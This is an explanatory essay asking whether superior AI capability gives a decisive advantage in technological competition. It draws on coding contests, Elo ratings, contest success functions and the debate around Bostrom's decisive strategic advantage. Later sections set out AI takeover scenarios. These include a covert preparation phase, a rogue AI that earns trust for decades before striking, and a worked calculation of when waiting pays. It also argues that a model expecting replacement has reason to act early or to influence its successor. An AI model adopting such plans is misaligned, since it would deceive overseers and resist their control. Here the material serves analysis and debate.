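# Does superior AI capability yield a decisive advantage in technological competition?

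## What the question is and how a decisive advantage is defined

The question is whether superior artificial intelligence (AI) capability yields a decisive advantage in technological competition. An AI system that solves problems better than its rivals will beat them some of the time. The dispute is over how often, and whether rivals with more money, machines or people can make up the difference. At the 2025 finals of the AtCoder World Tour, a programming championship in Tokyo, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat an OpenAI system. At the 2026 finals, no human came close, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

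That is strong evidence about programming contests but much weaker evidence about technological competition in general, where firms, laboratories and states compete for years, run slow experiments, build factories, copy one another and form alliances. None of that mattered in Tokyo, where the work consisted almost entirely of thinking. Much of mathematics, software and computer security resembles the contest because it needs little beyond intelligence, persistence and a computer. If greater capability wins reliably anywhere, it should do so in these fields first.

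Interest in the question comes from a larger claim that superior intelligence could bring dominance. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) argued that humans dominate other animals because of distinctive capabilities of the human brain, and that machines with greater general intelligence could likewise become extremely powerful. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, observes that much AI policy thinking now assumes that an actor with sufficiently more advanced AI could disempower any opponent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the same idea to international relations, warning that a state with this kind of decisive advantage could replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy.

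### Capability, resources and the size of a lead

Capability means how well a system solves cognitive problems, measured by its results on tasks. Raw resources are what a competitor brings besides thinking: money, materials, machines, territory and people. Much of the disagreement about AI is about how much of one makes up for a shortage of the other. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, reports a rough estimate by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely, and added in the discussion that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output.

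A commenter there, diegocaleiro, thought the requirement was too strong, because an AI project need not out-produce everybody if it can seize a small, well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal faster than the world economy grows. Christiano replied that AI seems better suited to production than to war, which also takes large investments in personnel and equipment, and that a dominant firm would be more likely to lose its assets to force than to take other people's. What a project needs to win therefore depends heavily on the kind of contest one has in mind.

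*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates task capability from strategic competence, the ability to anticipate how others will respond, allocate resources, and revise a plan when the first attempt fails. The two may overlap, but a rival firm, unlike a mathematics problem, changes in response to what is tried against it. A high score on fixed problems is therefore only indirect evidence of success against an opponent who adapts.

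An edge is a better than even chance of winning a contest on equal terms. A decisive advantage is a lead so large that the rival almost never wins, whatever it does with the resources it has. A player who wins 60 percent of games against an opponent has an edge but will still lose about 35 percent of best-of-three matches. Even a perfect record doesn't establish a decisive advantage if every opponent tried the same thing, because a rival might win by spending ten times as much or moving the contest to a different area.

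The economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) draws a similar distinction for whole economies in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND. He calls a time-limited lead a first-mover advantage. The advantage becomes decisive when it starts to feed on itself, as better AI leads to wider use, which brings learning and income that support still better AI and more hardware. The gap then widens until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in a relevant span of time, short of a large outside shock. This definition depends more on whether the gap keeps widening than on its size, so a modest lead can qualify. Sytsma uses a separate marker of severity, a hundredfold gap in income, to sort his simulations.

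### From one contest to world domination

Bostrom's own term, decisive strategic advantage, is much more demanding. An AI project has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted by Sytsma. Bostrom connects this with a singleton, which KatjaGrace summarises as a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. Under this definition, the question is whether one AI project could dictate the future.

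An AI's win in one contest does not establish a decisive advantage, though people easily treat it as if it did, partly because one win doesn't show that the AI would nearly always win in the same field. In December 2025 an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI took first place in a four-hour AtCoder optimisation contest against 804 human participants. It competed in real time, and its algorithm outperformed the solution the problem setters had in mind. Yet the agent's virtual rating, which draws on its whole record, put it only 66th among active users. It had often ranked high in earlier contests but had never won one.

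The other gap is between mastering a field and dominating the world. Nuclear war is the hard test, because the loser of almost any exchange can still do unbearable harm. In notes to a podcast episode on the subject, Rodriguez writes that even if AI made a first strike 95 percent effective, the geopolitical stakes would not change. If that means 95 percent of the weapons are destroyed, a country with 200 warheads keeps ten. The attacker also can't rehearse the strike on the actual target, so it could hardly be confident of the 95 percent.

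KatjaGrace adds a case in which the AI is better at practically everything but domination still does not follow. All copies of an AI program together could be worth far more than the joint efforts of humanity, but if different parties control the copies, no single actor dominates the world. She considers this the usual outcome of technological developments. In his part of the same post, Christiano attributes this to the fact that a small group usually sells or leases its technology, because the technology is more useful the more widely it is deployed.

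Later writers have adjusted Bostrom's definition in ways that change what would count as evidence. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* stresses that the notion is relative, since a technology that could have dominated the world of the year 1000 might not suffice today. It also notes that domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) emphasizes duration, describing a lead that its holder can maintain indefinitely or even increase. Bostrom separates having such an advantage from being willing to use it, but pimpale's definition requires both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while the actor's own development continues. He points to the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several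 American hawks wanted a preventive war, but President Eisenhower balked at the death toll. Whether the United States held a decisive strategic advantage in those years depends partly on the definition used.

### Patience, and the computing power that buys it

Patience can mean the ability to keep working or trying without tiring. Dębiak won his ten-hour final in 2025 and said he was "barely alive" at the end, according to GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions*. Software can keep going without tiring for as long as someone pays for the computers.

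The word can also mean willingness to wait when waiting pays off, and it is less obvious that an AI system is in a strong position here. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, the commenter SteveG imagined an advanced AI that stays unobtrusive for tens of thousands of years at a time while it improves itself. Pimpale argues nearly the opposite, that an actor that could already take over the world with near certainty has a strong incentive to act at once, since competitors may catch up and a later opportunity may not be as good. The two scenarios differ in what rivals are doing in the meantime. A hidden system can safely wait if nobody else is building anything better, but not if a stronger model comes out every few months. Timed contests measure tirelessness and provide almost no evidence about willingness to wait.

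Tirelessness depends on computing power, which is hard to classify as either a capability or a resource. It is clearly a resource in one respect. Sytsma lists it with data centres and energy as a physical limit on how much AI an economy can use, whatever the incentives. But it also affects how well a system performs. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reports that a small language model scored 291 points on the 2025 problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition for school pupils. With a procedure that repeatedly generates, evaluates and refines candidate solutions, the same model scored 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. The extra points came from test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while working on a problem, and from a good method for using it. The improvement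 could be described as greater capability, or as the same capability with more computing power.

Sakana AI's agent raises the same difficulty. It made 4,773 calls to two commercial language models during the four hours. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the contest problem, judged that humans were still more accurate in the part that called for careful consideration, but that they lacked the model's reasoning combined with an overwhelming amount of trial and error. On that reading, the agent's result depended a good deal on persistence, and all the calls together cost only about $1,300.

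A comparison between competitors therefore has to state how much computing power each side used. If a system wins with the same computing power as its rival, it has shown superior capability that extra computing doesn't explain. If it needs a hundred times as much, it has shown that more computing power can produce a win, but its owner's advantage lasts only until the rival buys as much. Computing power can't be equalized between an AI system and unaided humans, so the nearest substitute is to compare what each side costs.

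### Three kinds of rival

Most headline results pit an AI system against an unaided human, the weakest opponent it will meet. Outside organised contests, the opponent usually has tools. When a participant in the KatjaGrace discussion proposed imagining an AI against a human in high-frequency trading, another, Lumifer, answered that the human would more realistically be teamed up with a narrow AI. The reply cited a chess match in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, working with the older program Rybka, lost 0.5 to 3.5 against Stockfish 5, the best program of the day. Rybka was rated about 3050 and Stockfish 3290. The Elo system predicts expected scores from rating differences, and that gap alone would give Stockfish about 80 percent of the points. Four games are too few to tell whether Naroditsky helped at all, but they suggest that adding human judgement to a weaker program does not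 automatically make it equal to a stronger one.

The most important rival for a firm or state is a competitor with slightly weaker AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any cognitive work humans can), describes progress as a series of numbered capability levels. AI at level 30 might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage over a competitor at level 15, but no single step necessarily gives one, and there may be none over a competitor at level 29. An AI that would overwhelm today's world could therefore arrive when several competitors have AI that is nearly as capable. A follower can also close the gap by stealing the leader's model or training its own on the leader's outputs.

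Whether a lead is decisive then depends largely on the follower's lag, the time a competitor needs to reach the leader's current level. KatjaGrace reports Bostrom's point that even a short lag can be decisive if progress accelerates, because a project that starts just behind may be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a decisive lead is possible even without an intelligence explosion, in a transition like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he conceded that a key argument in the original had an important flaw and offered an improved version.

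### What different kinds of evidence can show

Arguments can show that an outcome is possible and which premise it depends on. For example, Christiano and diegocaleiro turn out to disagree about whether winning requires out-producing the world. Estimating how often the outcome would occur takes a formal model, and the estimate is only as good as the model's assumptions. Sytsma's main model assumes that AGI is a perfect substitute for human labour and leaves out misuse and loss of control, and he presents its results as structural dynamics under idealised conditions.

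Games are the best source of data on how often the more capable side wins, because players of known strength meet thousands of times and a handicap, such as a missing piece, can stand in for a shortage of resources. But games are artificial, since the rules stay fixed and the losing side cannot recruit an ally. Contests in programming and computer security are closer to paid technical work but offer far fewer trials. Research results include problems whose answers nobody knew in advance, but laboratories announce proofs more readily than failed attempts, so published successes are a poor guide to how often AI succeeds.

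The historical record is the only evidence that covers production, adoption, diplomacy and war together, but it is also the hardest to interpret, because the cases are few and each has many causes. Commenters on KatjaGrace's post disagreed even about the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. One took the conquests as proof that a few hundred men with superior technology can defeat millions. Others replied that the Spaniards also held leaders hostage, carried diseases they were immune to, and fought alongside local rebels who far outnumbered them.

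## The arguments that greater intelligence wins, and the objections

The case that a smarter competitor beats a richer one is still mostly an argument, because outside games and timed contests nobody has watched such a rivalry run its course. Bostrom supplied several of its steps. Others come from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he later wrote with Nate Soares. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

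1. Humans dominate other animals because of their intelligence.
2. Intelligence far above the human level is possible.
3. Greater intelligence produces better technology and better plans.
4. A competitor can turn better technology and plans into money, machines and other resources.
5. So a rival that starts with more resources but thinks less well will eventually lose.

In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, Betz (2017) reconstructs Bostrom's reasoning premise by premise and gives a much stronger version of the step from thinking to resources, in which even an early superintelligence could bring any resources on earth, including humans, under its control. Even if the argument fails at that scale, it could still hold for a contest in chip design.

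The argument that greater intelligence wins is empty if "intelligence" just means the ability to get what one wants, since the more intelligent side then wins by definition. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) noticed that he had been using this definition and that it made Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Magnus Vinding objects to the same conflation in *When Machines Improve Machines*. He points out that if everybody woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would drive no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which covers how narrow a target a mind can hit, in how many fields, and with how little computation. Whether greater intelligence wins is an open question only if intelligence means capability, which may or may not bring power.

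### Intelligence or culture

The usual evidence for the first step is a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. *AI can win a conflict against us*, an article on AISafety.info, argues that humans, though physically weaker, would win even if all the world's chimpanzees joined forces and matched them in number. Yudkowsky notes that the human cortex has roughly four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and the prefrontal cortex six times, but that humans seem to get much more than four times the real-world return. He warns against inferring a simple law of brain size from this.

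The objection is that humans had these brains long before they had much technology. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, observe that economic output has grown about 10,000-fold since the Scientific Revolution, though people have the same brains as hunter-gatherers did. Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and had more to build on. Vinding further argues that what people can achieve depends on their machines, their culture and an economy to which even the largest company contributes only a little. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise attribute human power to tools rather than raw intelligence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

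Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact that human brains have not changed. He argues that no generation could use the gains from agriculture, science or computers to make brains larger or faster, so there is no historical evidence of what happens when somebody can.

A simpler reply is that an AI system doesn't have to build a culture from nothing. Barak and Edelman estimate that an average worker takes in about two million tokens (word fragments) a year, while future models will train on a trillion or so, which is as much as a worker would take in over 500,000 years (they write five million, but their own figures give the lower number). Such a system inherits the written part of human culture, though not the factories, institutions or manual skills. The culture objection is therefore fairly weak against a firm's AI that starts with the internet and paying customers, though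 it would be very strong against an isolated machine.

### How far intelligence can rise

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue from physics that minds far above the human level are possible. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in sequence, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. They offer this as a bound on what is physically possible, not a forecast of how anyone will simulate a brain. Such a mind would also need no sleep, and could copy itself and share experiences among the copies.

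In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly rejects the idea that intelligence lies on a single scale. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns, which no human can do, and nobody has a measure that would rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus. He argues that minds are bundles of different abilities and that every design trades some of them against others, so no machine will be better at everything. He adds that every physical quantity has a limit and asks why the limit of intelligence should be far above the human level. He acknowledges that he could be wrong.

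The objection that intelligence has many dimensions weakens the argument less than it first appears to. A race to find flaws in software depends on a handful of abilities, and the system that excels at those will win even if it is poor at others. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough, and cite the conquistadors as a precedent. But superiority on one dimension guarantees less when a contest involves more of them, and a contest between firms over several years involves many.

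Even if intelligence has a limit, it could be far above human ability. In chess, Yudkowsky gives the program Deep Rybka 3 a rating of 3,202, well above any human champion's. Kelly's objection is stronger as an argument about cost. He thinks close imitation of human thought would need material so much like brain tissue that making a human would be cheaper, and Barak and Edelman doubt that AI systems will necessarily use energy more efficiently than people do. A highly intelligent system could cost more to run than its ideas earn, in which case it would not win many markets.

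### From thinking to technology

Bostrom calls the abilities that would matter most to an AI seeking control "cognitive superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, a post from the same reading group as *Superintelligence 7*, lists amplifying its own intelligence, strategizing, manipulating people, hacking and technology research. Barak and Edelman's account of Bostrom's table also includes economic productivity. One of these abilities can produce others. An AI good only at AI research could build itself social skills, and one good at technology research could prosper with only a basic grasp of how the economy works.

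People disagree about how much technology thinking alone can produce. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. A commenter at Understanding AI quotes this passage as an overstatement. Kelly calls beliefs like Yudkowsky's "thinkism" and writes that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

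In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei tries to locate the truth between these positions. He heads Anthropic, which sells AI, so he has an interest in high returns to intelligence, but he devotes a good deal of the essay to what limits them. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so extra pilots are little use once the planes run out. Similarly, one can ask how much greater intelligence helps with a given task and which other input runs out first.

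His first answer is the speed of the outside world. Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before. The second is data. Particle physicists, for example, have too few measurements to choose between their many ingenious theories. Third, some systems are so chaotic that even the most powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than existing computers can. The fourth is human constraints, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. The fifth is the laws of physics, which limit how densely anyone can pack transistors.

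Most of these limits weaken over time. A smart enough researcher may learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or may help build the next collider faster. Amodei therefore expects other factors to severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but less so later, as it is used to get around more of them. A commenter in the discussion thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks he is still too cautious, because nobody can be confident that a bottleneck is unavoidable without first applying far more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever devoted to one topic.

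Biology is Amodei's main example. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that more talented researchers could raise the rate tenfold or more. His reasons are that the same few people often make these discoveries, that many began as small projects with little money, and that some came late. For example, biologists had known of the bacterial immune mechanism CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. This is decent evidence that thinking was the limiting factor in some cases, but weaker evidence for a general rule, because people rarely keep track of equally clever hunches that failed.

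The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, is more pessimistic. Designers try something, watch it fail and change it, and in his view no amount of intelligence will simulate real materials well enough to replace that process. He may well be right, but greater intelligence could still give a company an advantage over its rivals. If two drug companies must both wait six weeks for a cell culture, the one that chooses better experiments still tends to finish first, because each wrong guess delays its rival by another six weeks. Money matters again when experiments can run side by side, because a company with fifty laboratories can test fifty guesses at once and needs only one to be right.

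### Plans in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman object to the claim that greater intelligence produces better plans, which is separate from the claim that it produces better technology. They compare strategy to weather forecasting. A sophisticated forecast is much more accurate than a simple rule for tomorrow's weather, but its advantage shrinks for later dates until it does no better than the seasonal average. They expect superior reasoning to lose its advantage in the same way when plans span many years and involve many people who react to one another, because events become too unpredictable. They therefore expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive.

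They support this with the scores of Swedish men on the army's cognitive tests. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, while heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored only 0.85 above it but earned three times as much. If processing information quickly made leaders succeed, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent. But chief executives' scores rise steadily with the size of the company, from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.85, which complicates the argument. The sample also provides little evidence about minds outside the human range.

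Barak and Edelman's other reason is that a system trained on a reward at the end of a long sequence has less to learn from as the sequence grows. If each step carries a 1 percent chance of a dead end, about 37 percent of attempts get through 100 steps, and about one in 23,000 gets through 1,000. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try again, but a company can't rerun a past year. Barak and Edelman wrote when GPT-3 was the leading example of a language model, and this part of their case depends on training methods that can change.

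One reader commented under the essay that an AI needs only a single long-range plan that works, so the essay would have to show that every such plan fails. That sets the burden of proof too high, but the average result across all plans is a poor guide to the best one. Another reader objected to the essay's claim that scientists work towards short-term goals. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Research programmes like that are common in technology, so the distinction between an engineer's work and a strategist's is less clear than the essay's argument requires.

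Even if the objection is correct, it applies only to some kinds of work. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass current human performance in software engineering, hacking and at least parts of scientific discovery, but they deny that it would have an advantage in running companies and countries, where unpredictability is greatest.

### From technology to resources

In 2013, Yudkowsky described one way an AI that starts with good ideas but owns almost nothing could get a factory by using equipment that is for hire. The AI first improves its own software and buys or steals time on other people's computers. It then works out how to predict protein structure and e-mails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours. It uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories, which make faster processors.

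Part of this scenario has happened. The AI system AlphaFold improved the prediction of protein structure so much that its creators won a Nobel Prize, but no molecular factories followed. This doesn't refute the scenario, because AlphaFold is a specialised tool that wasn't designed to build them. It does show that solving a famous intellectual problem doesn't necessarily lead quickly to the physical steps that come next.

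Vinding thinks the returns run out at those physical steps. Most machines and power plants already reach 15 to 40 percent of their maximum possible efficiency, so their efficiency can double only once or twice more. Building more of them takes energy and existing machines, however good the designs are. He argues that if a million times as many agents were writing software, hardware and energy would become the bottleneck, and further progress would again require growing the whole economy.

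Fukuyama adds that people can block a solution even when it is well understood. An engineer at a leading AI firm had suggested that advanced AI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities. Fukuyama answers that everybody already knows what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want higher bills, unionised workers fear for their jobs, and in some places armed gangs make their living by reselling water. An AI might understand all this perfectly and still be unable to change it. The example is strong, but a firm competing in technology can choose its market, and it will usually pick one where fewer people can block it.

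Patel argues that a clever outsider lacks trust, and that power comes mainly from the authority to get large numbers of people to cooperate, which cleverness doesn't confer. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete others in ordinary capitalist ways and doubts that a single AI will outthink everyone. A reader replied that thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI, all working towards the same goals, would look more like Britain than like Trevithick. If so, Patel's distinction between individuals and groups supports the argument that superior AI wins, provided that one owner, or one set of goals, directs all the copies.

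### Whether the richer rival can stay ahead

Winning some resources isn't enough to overtake a rival who has more and is also growing, so the argument requires gains from intelligence to produce further gains, which Yudkowsky calls returns on cognitive reinvestment. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, though he insists that the analogy is not evidence about minds. The reaction dies away if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1, and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

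An intelligence "fizzle" corresponds to k below 1. For example, if work *w* spent on self-improvement returns only log(*w*), reinvesting that return gives log(*w* + log(*w*)). Starting from 1,000 units and using natural logarithms, the sequence runs 6.908, 6.915, 6.915, so by the third round reinvestment adds almost nothing. With k slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up a world economy in which no single system has much influence, a view that Yudkowsky attributes to the economist Robin Hanson. Output might then double in anywhere from a month to a year, which leaves people some time to react. With k far above 1, the first system that can improve itself leaves everyone else behind.

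Delay matters as much as the size of the return. The Chicago reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons alone had produced the same k, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, a better program brings a prompt return and a new chip factory brings a delayed one. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but in a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace* he predicts that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit the effect. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is largely about how much of the improvement can happen without waiting for the physical world.

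History doesn't settle the value of k, and Yudkowsky warns against looking for one law. In chess, exponentially more computing power produces only a linear gain in rating, but a given rating gap means the same chance of winning however strong both players are. Better methods can also replace hardware. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations a second, while Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion, a gap at which the stronger player would be expected to score about 95 percent of the points. On the other side, growth in American total-factor productivity, the output that extra labour and capital don't explain, fell from 0.75 percent a year before the 1970s to 0.25 percent afterwards, while the number of scientific papers kept growing exponentially.

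Both sides use the chip maker Intel as an example. Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who says that Intel already improves itself, since faster chips help it design the next ones, yet its growth has slowed as it has become larger. Yudkowsky answers that the human designers in this loop never got faster. If chips double in speed every 18 months and the designers themselves ran on the chips, the next doubling would take 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and chip speed would become infinite after 36 months. He doesn't believe that figure, but he does think progress should be faster than the old trend. Naam's evidence can't rule that out, because it comes from a loop in which the designers' speed stayed the same. Several companies are now trying to remove human designers from the loop. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that one start-up,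 Recursive Superintelligence, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI.

The remaining objection is that the richer rival will use AI too. Barak and Edelman say that the relevant contest is between an AI with long-range plans and humans who have AI tools of their own. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers. Since checking a solution is easier than finding it, people can use work that they couldn't have produced. Chess supported this argument only for a time. Teams of humans and programs consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but Barak and Edelman say they know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human would add nothing.

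Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that people will keep control. They divide intelligence into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025) and expect human work to consist increasingly of directing and supervising AI, with tools such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and giving each system only the access it needs. In a later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they stress the long causal chain between a gain in capability and its effect on society, since AI brings benefits and risks only once somebody deploys it. Kapoor also said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that current systems aren't on track to reach general intelligence and that even capable ones need human and institutional choices before they can wield power.

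Critics question how long human control and slow adoption will limit AI. When machines replaced physical labor, people moved to mental work, and *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* asks what will be left for them when machines take over that too. Kalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, expects profit and the race between the United States and China to push AI through the obstacles faster. A more basic problem is that these limits explain why AI might not overpower humanity, but they apply to both sides when firms compete, since both have human managers and customers who are slow to adopt AI. If one firm has much better AI, AI tools help its rival close the gap only to the extent that the rival can buy, copy or build something nearly as good.

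### The argument from waiting

A system that lacks the resources to win today may instead be able to wait, gather what it needs and act later. Bostrom's takeover scenario includes a "covert preparation phase" in which an already superintelligent AI works out a robust plan for its long-term goals. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that this preparation could last decades, because an AI that doesn't age loses little by waiting. In his account, it can make itself useful, earn trust, and become part of power grids, finance, health care and supply chains. People then come to rely on it even for important decisions, and by the time it acts they can no longer resist effectively.

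The ability to copy itself and work without tiring helps an AI gather resources. Amodei assumes that the computers used to train a powerful model could later run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, which would provide a workforce that nobody has to recruit. But every copy needs hardware and electricity, so copying converts those resources into labor, and a system can't copy itself without access to computers.

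Waiting is risky even for software that doesn't age. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that the operators replace the system, somebody discovers its plan, or a rival overtakes it, its chance of lasting 20 years is only 12 percent. At 1 percent a year, it would be 82 percent. At the 10 percent risk, a system that has a 50 percent chance of succeeding today gains from waiting another year only if its chance of success, provided it survives the year, rises above 55.6 percent. Yampolskiy's scenario therefore requires a low annual risk. That is believable once the AI has become indispensable, but hardest to believe at the start, when the AI has the fewest resources and the most to gain from waiting.

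Replacement is an especially awkward risk for an AI that waits to act. Under Yudkowsky's instrumental convergence thesis, most goals give an AI reason to gather resources and to keep its own preferences from changing. Replacement would be a loss to such a system only if its developers had trained the successor to have different goals. A model that expects to be retired within months therefore has a reason to act early or to try to influence what replaces it, and pimpale's argument for acting at once fully applies to it. Waiting also gives opponents time to prepare. Barak and Edelman suggest that people with AI tools could greatly increase the amount of software with mathematically proven security, which would make a later attack harder than an early one.

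The calculation is different for a company that waits, because it loses nothing when it replaces its own model with a better one, and it keeps the money, customers and data that the old model brought in. It can still go bankrupt or fall behind, so it needs enough income to survive the wait. Its ability to wait depends at least as much on its finances as on its AI.

### What observations would bear on the premises

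Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumed returns on cognitive investment as a formal curve and say which historical facts would refute it. Few later writers have done so. Nearly all the premises are empirical, but some are much easier to test than others.

Nobody can rerun human evolution to separate the effects of intelligence from those of culture, but a fair substitute is to compare two AI systems with the same training data, tools and computing budget but different capability. If the better one wins by only a little, accumulated culture and equipment contribute more to success than intelligence does. How far intelligence can rise above the human level is easier to investigate one field at a time, by checking whether performance levels off near that of the best humans or keeps rising. If Kelly is right about trade-offs, systems that improve at one kind of thinking will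 get worse, or at least stop improving, at others.

For technology, the useful measure is how many experiments a discovery takes. More capable systems are getting around Amodei's limits if they need far fewer experiments, but not if they only analyse the results faster. If Barak and Edelman are right, the advantage of better forecasters and planners shrinks as the horizon lengthens, which a tournament with questions set one month, one year and five years ahead could measure. Exam results are of little use for any of this. As Narayanan points out in a set of slides, AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

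Testing whether better technology leads to greater resources requires real money, with AI-run businesses starting on small budgets and competing against better-funded ones that also use AI. To test the conclusion that resources won't save the weaker thinker, organisers need to run contests with different handicaps and measure how much extra money or equipment cancels a given gap in capability. The argument from waiting is the hardest to test, because a system that is successfully biding its time looks the same as one that has no such plan. But observers can measure how long operators keep a model in service and how quickly rivals match it, which together determine how much a system risks by waiting.

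## Models of how a capability gap becomes a chance of winning

Calculating how much money or equipment offsets a capability gap requires a rule that converts capability and resources into a chance of winning. Several short formulas do this, and their results for a smarter but poorer competitor are very different, mostly because of assumptions that are easy to miss.

### Elo ratings

Elo ratings rest on one short formula. If the stronger player leads by d points, then

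expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the Elo rating system, a lead of 200 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.76, 400 points gives 0.91 and 800 points gives 0.99. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten, so no lead makes a win certain. A draw counts as half a win, so an expected score of 0.76 could mean winning 76 percent of games and losing the rest, or winning 52 percent and drawing 48 percent.

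A stronger player is more likely to win a contest made up of many games than a single game. A player who wins each game with probability 0.76, with no draws, wins a best-of-seven match about 94 percent of the time. Firms that compete over many generations of a product are in a similar position, because luck tends to even out. Luck matters much more if the outcome depends on one contract or one technical standard.

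The formula assumes that a single number describes a player's strength against every opponent. If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, the formula predicts that A will score 0.91 against C, even if C's style happens to trouble A. Chess fits this assumption fairly well, though weaker players do somewhat better than Elo's original version predicted. A rating also holds only for the conditions in which the player earned it. We can't use an 800-point lead on equal computers to predict what would happen if the rival bought a hundred times as many.

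### Contest success functions

Economists who study lobbying, lawsuits and wars bring resources in with a contest success function, which Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, defines as a formula that gives each player's probability of winning from the efforts of all of them. In the most common version, with effort E taken as capability times resources, the first side's chance is

E₁^r / (E₁^r + E₂^r)

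The exponent r sets how reliably the side with more effort wins. The contest approaches a pure lottery as r falls towards zero, and the side with more effort always wins as r grows without limit (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013, *Contest functions*).

Suppose a firm has ten times its rival's capability but one twentieth of the resources. Its effort, the product of the two, is half the rival's, so its chance of winning is 33 percent at r = 1 and 6 percent at r = 4. If its capability rose fourfold, to 40 times the rival's, its chance would be 67 percent at r = 1 and 94 percent at r = 4. A high exponent favours the firm with the larger product, whether that comes from capability or money. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with an exponent above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with an exponent below 1 "poor-rewarding".

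Elo's formula for the expected score is a contest success function with r = 1, where a player's strength is 10 raised to the power of rating/400. Tenfold capability then adds 400 points and a twentyfold shortage of resources subtracts 520, which leaves the firm 120 points behind, again with a 33 percent chance of winning. Handicap games in chess directly measure this kind of trade-off between skill and resources.

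The result also depends on where capability enters the formula. In a variant that Jia and colleagues discuss, the abler side's edge stays outside the exponent, so tenfold capability multiplies the odds of winning by ten whatever r is. For the firm with ten times the capability and a twentieth of the resources, the two versions compare as follows:

| Exponent r | Capability multiplies effort | Capability multiplies the odds |
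|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 69% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 20% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 6% | 0.006% |

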